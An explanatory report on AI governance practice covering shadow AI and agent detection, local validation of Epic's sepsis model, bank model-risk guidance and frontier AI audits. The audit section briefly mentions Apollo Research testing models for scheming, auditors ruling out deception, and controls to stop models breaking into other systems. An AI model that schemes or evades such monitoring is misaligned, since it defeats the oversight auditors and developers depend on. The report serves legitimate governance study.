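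Staff welcomed the duty to keep logs because logs helped them trace errors customers had reported. They rated the benefit of formal technical documentation, beyond compliance, as "negligible", and thought formal risk management was more useful to auditors than to them. This was one small company that builds AI products, and a researcher who worked there ran the session, so the findings may not apply to a hospital or a retailer. They do show that a company can hold a certificate while its developers know little about the procedures behind it. An adopter could design its own forms to ask mostly for things the owner will use, such as a log of the tool's mistakes.

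### How far practice lags policy

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, provides the largest body of data on corporate practice, drawn from public information on 2,972 companies, most of them large. About 44% published an AI strategy, and 76% of those showed no evidence of a policy for evaluating the quality of the data used to train AI systems. Board or committee oversight of AI was fairly common, at 40%, but only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems, and 2.7% reported a formal register of AI models. Of the 447 companies that said they used AI in human resources, 7.4% said they consulted the people responsible for diversity and inclusion.

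A company may follow a practice without disclosing it, as the report acknowledges. It has good reason to publish a strategy, which may impress investors, and little reason to publish a list of its internal software. The 2.7% figure is therefore probably far below the share of companies that keep some kind of inventory. *The human cost of the AI governance gap* (Fowler, 2026), a summary from the foundation, states that 72% of companies conduct no AI impact assessments, but the report found only that 72% did not report conducting any.

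The figure on training data also needs care because the foundation counted policies on bought systems as well as those built in-house, and an adopter that buys all its AI has to rely on its vendors to handle training data. Adopters can more easily control the data they share with outside AI providers, but only about one in five companies with an AI strategy reported a policy on this.

*New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) reported an earlier analysis of 1,000 companies. About three-quarters of companies with an AI strategy had management-level oversight, but only 41% gave employees access to their AI policies or required them to acknowledge the rules. These figures also come from company disclosures, but if they are roughly right, many employees have never seen the rules they are supposed to follow.

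Few companies seem to say they follow NIST's framework or the ISO standard. In the larger dataset, 13% of companies said they followed a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 12% cited NIST's and 10% cited ISO/IEC standards, or less than 2% of all companies in each case. More than half of those following a framework cited the EU's AI Act. Companies may use NIST's steps without saying so, but they seem more likely to commit publicly to following a law than voluntary guidance.

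### Shadow AI

AI inventories fail mainly because of shadow AI, the tools that staff use without their employer's approval or knowledge. Even if a company thoroughly reviews every product on its list, its staff may still put confidential contracts into a free chatbot.

Recent surveys find that shadow AI is common, but their estimates vary widely. Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 (HCAMag, *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*) and found that between a fifth and a third used AI outside the control of their IT department (Help Net Security, *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*). In a Cybernews survey of more than 1,000 American employees, 59% used unapproved tools, as did 93% of executives and senior managers (Journal of Accountancy, *Lurking in the shadows*). Microsoft's *Rise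 in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* found that 71% of British employees had used unapproved consumer AI at work, and put weekly use at 51%.

The estimates differ partly because the questions were worded differently, and more people have tried a tool once than use it every week. Microsoft and Lenovo sell AI products to employers, so they gain if employers worry about the alternatives. The true share probably varies a lot between companies. The figure for executives, if roughly right, is a particular problem for governance because staff copy executives, who also approve the rules.

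Adopters that list their uses of AI by asking staff will miss some. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. Some of the hidden use was probably permitted, since people may hide their use of AI for fear that colleagues will think less of the work.

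AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer instead of just answering questions, make the inventory even harder to maintain. An agent acts with its user's access rights and can install software or write scripts that nobody has listed. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites a survey in which only 14.4% of technical teams said their agents went live with full security and IT approval. The paper infers that most agents go live without adequate review. That may be too strong, because some of the other teams' agents may have had partial approval.

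Canale and Soulis built a program that looks for such agents on Windows computers every hour, mainly by checking which programs connect to known AI services. They tested it on one computer with 12 artificial agents and a set of harmless programs, and repeated the test five times. It found every agent in most of the runs, and raised no false alarms over programs that behaved like agents but connected to other services. About one scan in three caught an agent that ran only now and then. If the scans were independent, eight in a working day would catch that agent 96% of the time. But the program cannot detect agents on an employee's personal laptop, so employees can avoid detection by using one.

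### Banning tools or supplying them

Some employers respond to shadow AI with a ban. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after staff uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which bans left nearly as much risk as baseline measures did. That result depends on the modellers' assumptions about how staff respond, so interviews with people who work under bans are a useful check.

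Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight worked for companies that banned generative AI, and five of them said they used it secretly. Three interviewees used it on their personal laptops. One person who sometimes supervised other employees had "turned a blind eye" to it because the work seemed better in some ways. The interviewees had more to gain from AI than most of their colleagues, since it let them do visual tasks without asking for help, so the proportion who used it secretly can't be generalised to all employees. But the interviews show that a ban can lead employees to hide their AI use from their employer, sometimes with a superior's consent.

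Supplying approved tools gives staff less reason to hide their AI use. The Lenovo survey linked unsanctioned use to employers who provided neither tools nor training. But supplying tools doesn't end shadow AI. In the global survey, 70% of those who used AI at work used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. Fortune (2025) reported an MIT study in which 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions, while employees at more than 90% regularly used personal AI tools. If both figures describe the same companies, at least 30% of companies had bought subscriptions and still had staff using personal tools.

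Staff use other tools when the approved one is worse, or when they can't use it at all. Cha and colleagues interviewed a blind employee whose company had built its own version of ChatGPT, which was inaccessible to him. Employers should therefore test a tool with the people who will depend on it before announcing that it has replaced the others.

Nobody seems to have compared the number of leaks at similar companies that banned AI tools and those that supplied them. On the evidence so far, supplying a good tool and banning a few specific acts looks better than a general ban. People can follow a rule such as "Do not put applicants' CVs into a personal account" if they have an approved place to put the CVs. Similarly, when Canale and Soulis's program finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge instead of blocking the agent.

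### Whether review slows useful work

Managers often object, with some reason, that review delays tools that would save time. Even after a workshop meant to show staff the benefits of governance, seven of the eight people in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's study agreed that governance competed with product improvement for limited time and resources. Delay can also leave the inventory incomplete, because an employee who has to wait six weeks for a meeting summariser may use a free one in the meantime and never mention it.

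The usual reply is that risk tiers spare low-risk uses from lengthy review. In an invented example, an employer receives 200 proposals a year and spends ten hours reviewing each, or 2,000 hours in total. With tiers, it might spend half an hour on each of 150 low-risk proposals, eight hours on each of 40 medium-risk ones and 60 hours on each of the ten riskiest. The total would fall to 995 hours, even though the riskiest proposals would get six times as much review time. Such a saving is realistic as long as most uses are minor. The employer could also promise an answer on low-risk tools within two days and let staff go ahead if it misses the deadline. High-risk tools should still require explicit approval.

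Risk tiers work only if people describe their plans honestly, and a lighter review for low-risk uses gives them a reason not to. Cha and colleagues interviewed someone whose use of AI was at risk of restriction and who deliberately kept the description of it "quite generic". Similarly, a recruiter could register an applicant-ranking tool as "document summaries" and get approval the same afternoon.

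Spot checks can catch some misclassified uses. If eight of the 150 uses rated low-risk belonged in a higher tier, checking 30 at random would have an 84% chance of finding at least one. The reviewer should watch someone use the tool for ten minutes rather than ask for a second form, which would probably repeat the first.

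## How hospitals and banks test an AI system before relying on it

The first evidence an approver sees about a high-risk system usually comes from the vendor, who tested it on other organisations' patients or borrowers. Local validation checks whether those results hold for the hospital's or bank's own. Researchers have repeatedly tested a widely used hospital program that warns of sepsis, and found that the results depend heavily on how a hospital sets up its test. American bank regulators have had guidance on similar checks since 2011.

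### Running the test in a hospital

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection, and it can damage a patient's organs. About a third of patients who die in American hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives. Suppose a hospital is considering software that scores every patient's risk of sepsis and alerts a nurse when the score passes a set level.

The hospital first writes down the decision the alert should inform, which here is whether a nurse should examine a patient nobody yet suspects of having sepsis. An alert about someone already on antibiotics for sepsis changes little, so the test should exclude scores produced after treatment begins.

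The hospital then chooses its test cases, which should include every patient over several months from the wards that would use the software. Its doctors should agree on a definition of sepsis before they see any results. Past records are the quickest source of cases, but live data can be messier because laboratory results arrive late and staff correct entries afterwards.

The next step is therefore a silent run, in which the software scores current patients but nobody treating them sees the scores. Hiding the scores also keeps the alerts from influencing the diagnoses used to check them. Doctors who saw an alert might order a blood culture and antibiotics, and common definitions of sepsis count those orders as signs of infection.

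After the run, staff compare the scores with what happened to each patient. They calculate the software's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it caught), the number of false alarms for each true one, and how many hours of warning it gave. They repeat this by age, sex, ethnic group and ward, which requires many cases. With 200 sepsis cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. For a group with only 20 of them, the margin is about 21 points, so the software could perform much worse for that group without staff being able to tell from the test.

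The hospital also has to choose the alert level. A lower level catches more cases but interrupts staff more often, and a ward with two nurses free at night cannot answer thirty alerts. Once the hospital knows how many cases each level would catch and how many alerts it would produce, its AI committee can approve the software, limit it to certain wards, have it retuned on local data, or refuse it. The committee should set a date for retesting at the same meeting, and retest sooner if the vendor updates the software or if the laboratory's methods or the mix of patients changes.

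### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

Epic Systems sells the patient-record software that more than half of American hospitals and health systems use. By 2021 hundreds of hospitals also had its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 27,697 adults across 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted a stay as flagged if the score reached 6.

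Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of those with sepsis. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught only 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). It also flagged about 7.3 patients without sepsis for each one it flagged correctly. In a hospital that admits 100 such patients a day, it would flag about 18, two of them with sepsis, and miss another four or five who had it. If a nurse spent 20 minutes checking each flagged patient, the checks would take six hours a day.

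Many of the 843 patients the alert correctly identified were already getting proper treatment, and only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

A common measure of such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

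Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated each from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise as sepsis, and when. Singh considered the definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he didn't think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

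Epic replied that Michigan had used a low alert level and pointed to a 4% fall in sepsis deaths elsewhere, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A higher alert level would have reduced the false alarms, but the model would have missed at least as many cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the alert level. The model may not have caused the fall in deaths, because hospitals that install a sepsis alert often try to improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time.

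The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study at the same health system, which tested how much the timing of the scores matters. It covered 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay. That fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before a blood culture was ordered. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors were already worried, such as the tests and treatments they ordered. A hospital that tested it on whole stays would have got a better result than Epic advertised, and would have bought software that mostly flagged patients its doctors already suspected had sepsis.

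### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retune using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four American health systems. At each site, they set the alert level that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

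| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert level needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False alarms per true one | 6.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Typical warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

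The new version did better than the old one at every site and alert level, and it passed the test that the old one had failed at Michigan. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. They also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no group for which the model was clearly worse after accounting for how common sepsis was in the group.

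The differences between the sites are the best argument for local testing. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's alert level of 35 instead of the 14 its own patients needed, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model had its highest AUC at MetroHealth but gave more false alarms per true alarm there than at Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among MetroHealth's patients. It did worse at the two sites that consisted only of specialist academic hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern for the first version across nine hospitals, with worse results where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

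A hospital also needs to know which patients the test left out. The model is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before having a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching only about 42% of all cases.

The apparent rate of false alarms also depends on whether one counts patients or individual scores. The figures in the table count each visit once, but a patient who stays for a week gets hundreds of scores, many of which can be above the alert level. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that the new version had an AUC of 0.86 when counting patients but only 0.62 when counting individual scores, with roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital can silence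 repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. A manager deciding which patients to put on a watch list can reasonably count patients, but a nurse will care more about the number of alerts.

### Which hospitals test their models

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) studied how American hospitals use and test predictive models. About 65% of hospitals used them, the University of Minnesota reports, but only 61% of those tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally than those that relied on their record-software vendor. The hospitals that relied on a vendor therefore tested less, even though they knew less about how their models worked.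 Richer hospitals and members of larger health systems also tested more.

In a national survey in 2024, 71% of hospitals with predictive models had tested most or all of them for accuracy on their own data, up from 63% a year earlier. The share that had tested most or all of them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. But 41% of independent hospitals had tested most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system. Small rural hospitals and those run by local or state government also lagged.

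The hospitals reported these answers themselves, and about half of those approached did not respond. The answers also don't show whether a test was good. A hospital that had scored Epic's first model on whole stays and got 87% could truthfully have said that it had tested the model on its own data. A small hospital may have too few sepsis cases for a reliable result on its own, so it would do better to pool its results with similar hospitals than to skip the test.

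### Whether local testing changes care

The four-site study gives some evidence that replacing and retuning a model can improve alerts. When set to catch 60% of cases, the first version produced 6 to 13 false alarms for each true one, depending on the site, and the second produced 3 to 7. The study did not measure deaths. All four sites had also retuned the new version on their own patients, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from retuning and how much from a better model.

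Bad results don't always lead hospitals to withdraw a model. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, 95 health care organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 were still using the original, according to figures Epic gave Wong, Currey and colleagues. Some may have tested the original and found it worked well enough, since its AUC reached 0.84 at one of the four sites. Others may have lacked the staff to make the change.

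Relying on a model also makes it harder to test a replacement. Wong, Currey and colleagues would ideally have run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals needed a working alert for their patients, so the researchers let the new version trigger alerts and ran only the old one silently. A hospital that tests before the first purchase avoids this problem because its staff do not yet rely on the alerts.

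Researchers have tested how sepsis alerts affect treatment. In 2022, for example, Tarabichi and colleagues published a randomised trial on the timing of antibiotics in an emergency department. Such trials compare care with and without an alert, so they don't show whether local validation saves lives. To learn that, researchers would have to compare hospitals that validate their models with similar hospitals that don't, or follow patients before and after a test led a hospital to change its alerts. Local validation reliably finds models that work badly, and the case for it depends on the inference that if a hospital acts on the results, it should waste less of its nurses' time and miss fewer patients.

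### How banks manage model risk

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, detect fraud and estimate how much they could lose. American regulators issued guidance on managing the risks of these models, known as SR 11-7, in 2011. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the idea that people who did not build a model should challenge it.

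The revised guidance calls this "effective challenge". The people who do it need enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed. A junior analyst who finds a serious flaw but can't delay the launch lacks that standing.

Suppose a bank has built a model that predicts how many small businesses will fail to repay their loans. Validators start with its design. If the developers used data only from years with low interest rates, the validators might ask how the model performs on older loans from a recession. They might also ask whether a simpler model performs equally well. Then they compare the model's predictions with what happened. If it predicted that 200 of 10,000 borrowers (2%) would default, 210 defaults could easily be chance, but 320 means that either the model is wrong or the economy has changed.

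The validators can then limit how the bank uses the model. They might allow it only for established firms with loans below $500,000, or have the bank add a margin to the model's predictions until the developers have corrected the model. Under the guidance, a bank should consider further analysis before extending a model to a new purpose, because even an accurate model can cause losses when staff apply it to the wrong question. After approval, the bank keeps checking how changes in its customers, products and markets affect the model. As with risk tiers, a model that affects a large part of the bank's business gets more scrutiny than a minor one.

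A bank normally validates a model before using it. If it urgently needs the model sooner, it should tell users about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. When a vendor keeps its code and data secret, the bank should learn what it can about the design and compare the model's results with actual outcomes.

Banks usually find it harder than hospitals to check a model's predictions. A hospital can find out whether a patient with a low score developed sepsis, usually within days. A bank may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults and, like an employer that screens job applicants, never learns how those it rejected would have done. The bank can therefore tell from its records that a model is too generous much more easily than that it is too harsh. To detect excessive harshness, it could approve a small random sample of applicants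 just below the cut-off and accept some extra defaults.

The 2026 guidance is less demanding than it may sound. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set no such threshold in 2011, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also gives more weight to the rigour of a validation than to the validators' place in the organisation. That is sensible for a bank with few specialists, but rigour is harder for supervisors to check than an organisation chart.

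The regulators justify their approach with supervisory experience and industry comments, and their guidance contains no figures on whether validation reduces losses. Ellul and Yerramilli's study of bank risk functions offers indirect support, but it did not measure model validation separately. A bank could produce better evidence from its own records by listing the errors its validators found before launch and estimating what each would have cost. Those estimates would depend heavily on whether the bank assumes someone else would have caught each error.

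### What the bank guidance leaves out

A footnote in the revised guidance excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The regulators considered both too new and fast-changing to include. Banks must still apply their general risk management to these systems. The OCC announced that the regulators would ask for information on how banks use AI.

In November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess banks' AI systems. It uses the term "Super Intelligence", which comes from a recent executive order and covers everything the government used to call AI. Examiners are to look at what could happen if a system fails, how much authority it has and how closely people oversee it, rather than how advanced the technology is. The framework gives the example of a simple program with permission to start payments, which could be riskier than a sophisticated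 model that only helps staff draft documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. The framework suggests that banks adapt validation to systems that change often or give different answers to the same question. A bank might also monitor both average performance and rare but serious failures, and plan how it would suspend a system and operate without it.

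American banks have fuller guidance for validating a traditional credit-scoring model than for validating an AI agent that could move customers' money. Regulators can reasonably defend this gap, since detailed instructions written in April might have been out of date by November. But a bank that wants to deploy agents quickly now has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as adequate testing.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

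The sepsis model predicts one thing and outputs one number, and Epic released its second version four years after the first. The hospital's and the bank's testing methods are less suited to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of these models.

A test result applies only to the version tested, and an update can change a general-purpose model's behaviour within days, as happened with GPT-4o. An organisation can negotiate to keep an older version for a time, but the vendor will eventually retire it. The organisation can also save a few hundred test cases and rerun them after every update. This catches changes only in the tasks those cases cover, so someone has to add new cases as staff find new uses.

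A bigger difficulty is that staff may use one system for many tasks. A hospital might buy an assistant to summarise patients' notes and then find that doctors also ask it about drug doses. Good test results on summaries are little evidence that its answers about doses are reliable. The hospital should therefore test and approve each use in its inventory separately, and block or forbid all other uses.

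Even a single task can need a very large test if the errors are rare but serious. Suppose the assistant leaves a dangerous allergy out of one summary in a thousand. The hospital would have to check about 3,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours, and a major update could make much of the work obsolete. The hospital could shorten the test by choosing only patients with serious allergies, but then it would find only the kinds of error it had thought to look for.

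Reviewers may also disagree about what a correct answer is. Doctors disagree about the definition of sepsis, but a hospital can choose one and apply it to every patient. Summaries are harder to mark because two good doctors might summarise the same case differently and both be right. A practical test can concentrate on errors nearly everyone would recognise, such as a wrong drug, an invented test result or a missing allergy. Several doctors should first mark the same summaries independently. If they often disagree about which errors are serious, a precise score for the assistant would mean little.

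Another AI model could mark the summaries cheaply enough to make large tests affordable, but it might miss the same errors as the assistant, especially if both came from the same developer. Doctors would still need to check a random sample of its marks, including those for summaries it passed as correct.

Silent runs are also less informative for these systems. A hospital can hide the sepsis model's score from staff and still learn how accurate it is. But a doctor using an assistant asks follow-up questions based on its answers, and an agent's next step depends on the result of its last one. A bank can test an agent in a simulated copy of its systems, but customers will make requests that nobody thought to simulate, so the bank may have to start with a small group of customers and have staff approve every action. It can also block the agent from sending payments and test whether the block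 works.

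## What internal and external audits check, and what they have changed

Auditors should have had no part in building, buying or approving the system, but a hospital that validates its own sepsis software relies on staff who work alongside the people who want to use it. Auditors can check how a model behaves, whether the organisation's procedures work, or whether the organisation has kept its own commitments. A good result on one is little evidence about the others. A developer might have a model that behaves well but be careless about security, or it might meet every commitment in a safety framework that requires very little.

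### What an auditor needs

| What the auditor examines | Typical question | Access | Criteria | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model's behaviour | Can a determined user get it to help with an attack? | The model with its safeguards on and off, its written reasoning, and enough time | Tests and pass marks fixed before anyone sees the results | Freedom to choose the tests and publish bad results |
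| An organisation's procedures | Do staff respond to serious alerts in time? | Logs, incident records and private interviews | A recognised control standard or the organisation's written procedure | No part in designing or running the procedure |
| Compliance with its promises | Did every release get the promised review? | Past versions of the rules, internal reports and the dates of decisions | The text of the promise | No stake in the release, and a way to report past the executives who approved it |

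Outsiders can test a product on sale without permission, but they see only what customers see. Deeper tests need the developer's cooperation. When Apollo Research tested two OpenAI models for scheming in 2025, OpenAI let Apollo read the models' internal reasoning for a limited time and at a limited rate. Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra showed that the time allowed matters as much as the access.

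An auditor checking a procedure has to look at what staff did as well as what the rules require. While OpenAI was developing Astra, for example, staff were supposed to stop work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. An auditor could pick 30 alerts at random and compare the times in the logs. If staff had broken the rule for one alert in ten, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one breach. The auditor could then interview staff to find out whether they had ignored the alerts or never received them.

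*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from a review of whether the framework is good enough. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews. A compliance reviewer can't fault a company for breaking a promise it has withdrawn, such as Anthropic's promise to pause. Vague promises are also hard to check, because a reviewer asked whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk must either invent a standard or accept the company's.

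Audits also differ in how much assurance they provide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels. At level 1, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole, including internal deployment and how executives make safety decisions. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 soon for the leading ones, since levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A company determined to mislead its auditors could therefore probably still do so.

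Money is the usual threat to auditors' independence. An auditor who earns a hypothetical $3 million a year from one developer could lose $15 million in fees over five years by writing a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and people to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and research into other ways of paying for audits. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and might gain from more demand for audits, though these rules would also restrict their employers.

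### Setting up internal audit at a developer

Internal auditors can see more than outsiders and follow a problem for longer. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about risk management, but lets them choose who. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe what an audit team could do in that role. They found little evidence that outside checks on developers went beyond individual models and security certificates to cover the governance of the whole company.

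In one proposed design, a chief audit executive leads the internal audit team and reports directly to the board. The executive proposes an audit plan for roughly the next year, focused on the failures that would do the most damage, and the board approves it. Professional standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter.

An audit team could audit the model, the systems around it, or the company's governance. Auditing the model might mean checking whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can really do. This gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release, and goes out of date as users find new ways around the safeguards. Auditing the surrounding systems means checking who can access unreleased models, whether thieves could copy the weights, and whether staff could contain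 an incident. Experienced IT auditors have many of the skills for this.

Governance audits check who may approve a release, whether bad news reaches the board, and whether the company keeps its published commitments. They are the cheapest kind of audit, and their findings last longest, but they can miss serious technical failures. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had left known software flaws unpatched. A new audit team would probably do best to start with systems and governance together, because outside evaluators already test the models.

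Internal auditors normally have unrestricted access to information. At a developer that could include model weights, which would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands, so Gomez and colleagues match access to the task:

- Organisation charts, policies and board minutes are essential for planning an audit and provide much of the evidence on governance.
- Written procedures and system documentation are also essential for planning, and they let auditors judge whether the company has designed a control well.
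- Interviews, walkthroughs and incident records show whether staff use the control. At Boeing, auditors of the 737 MAX programme found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.
- Logs, test results and sometimes the model itself are necessary for checking technical controls. Auditors can examine the most sensitive material in a secure room or during short, monitored sessions.

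If the company withholds something important, the auditors should state how this limits their conclusions.

Choosing between employees and an outside firm for the audit team involves a similar compromise. Employees know the company and work within its security systems, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. Engineers who join from a safety team also need a waiting period before they audit controls they helped build. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it has to learn the company's technology and handle its confidential information. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. A company can also change its approach as it grows. The British bank Monzo started with an outsourced audit team, then used a mixed one, and had a largely in-house team by 2024.

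Timing is harder to solve. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but major AI models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after warning that the model might have reached the Critical level, so a rapid review that began with the warning would have finished after the launch. Internal audit therefore can't easily serve as another release gate, but it can check beforehand that the existing gate works and afterwards that people used it. Automated checks of logs and access controls can run continuously between audits, although someone then has to audit the checking software.

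A safety team tries to find out whether a model is dangerous. Internal auditors check that team's work and whether the company acts on its findings. They might take the last five releases and establish when the testers finished, what they recommended, which conditions executives set, and whether engineers met those conditions before launch. They would interview the testers without the testers' managers present. They would then give the board a list of failures, with the person responsible and the deadline for correcting each one, and return after three months to inspect the corrections themselves.

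Gomez and colleagues base their case for these audits on practice in other industries, because they have no results from developers that have tried them. Auditors would also ask busy safety staff for documents and interviews, possibly while those staff were responding to an incident, so a poorly planned audit could make a developer less safe for a few weeks.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal and external audits. They signed it at a meeting meant to address Americans' fears about AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

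*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should hear from all of them and make sure the problems they find get fixed. This closely resembles the three lines model, with an outside auditor added. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

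The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) give the details. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

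These commitments remain voluntary, and as Stan points out, they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet every deadline before anyone had audited anything. The deadlines are also in an awkward order. The auditor arrives up to a month before the minimum standards, so it may have no agreed criteria at first. If it helps write the standards, it will later have to judge its own work. The board committee may meet on the day the standards take effect, when it could confirm that they exist but not that they work.

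The deadlines may still be useful. Developers that had no external auditor will have to choose one, and directors will have a reason to ask what that auditor can see. Because the companies compete, a public date also makes it embarrassing to be the only one without an auditor in January. How useful the deadlines are depends largely on the audit contracts, because the deadlines do not cover what access an auditor must get or whether anyone outside the company will read the findings.

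### How California could verify compliance with SB 53

Developers covered by SB 53 have a legal duty to follow their published frameworks, so verifying compliance matters more than it would under a voluntary accord. According to the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, California has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also want the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI.

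The more detailed a framework is, the easier it is to check whether the developer has followed it. Almost any testing would satisfy a promise of "appropriate testing". If the developer promises that an outside team will test the final version for two weeks, an official can ask for the dates and the team's name.

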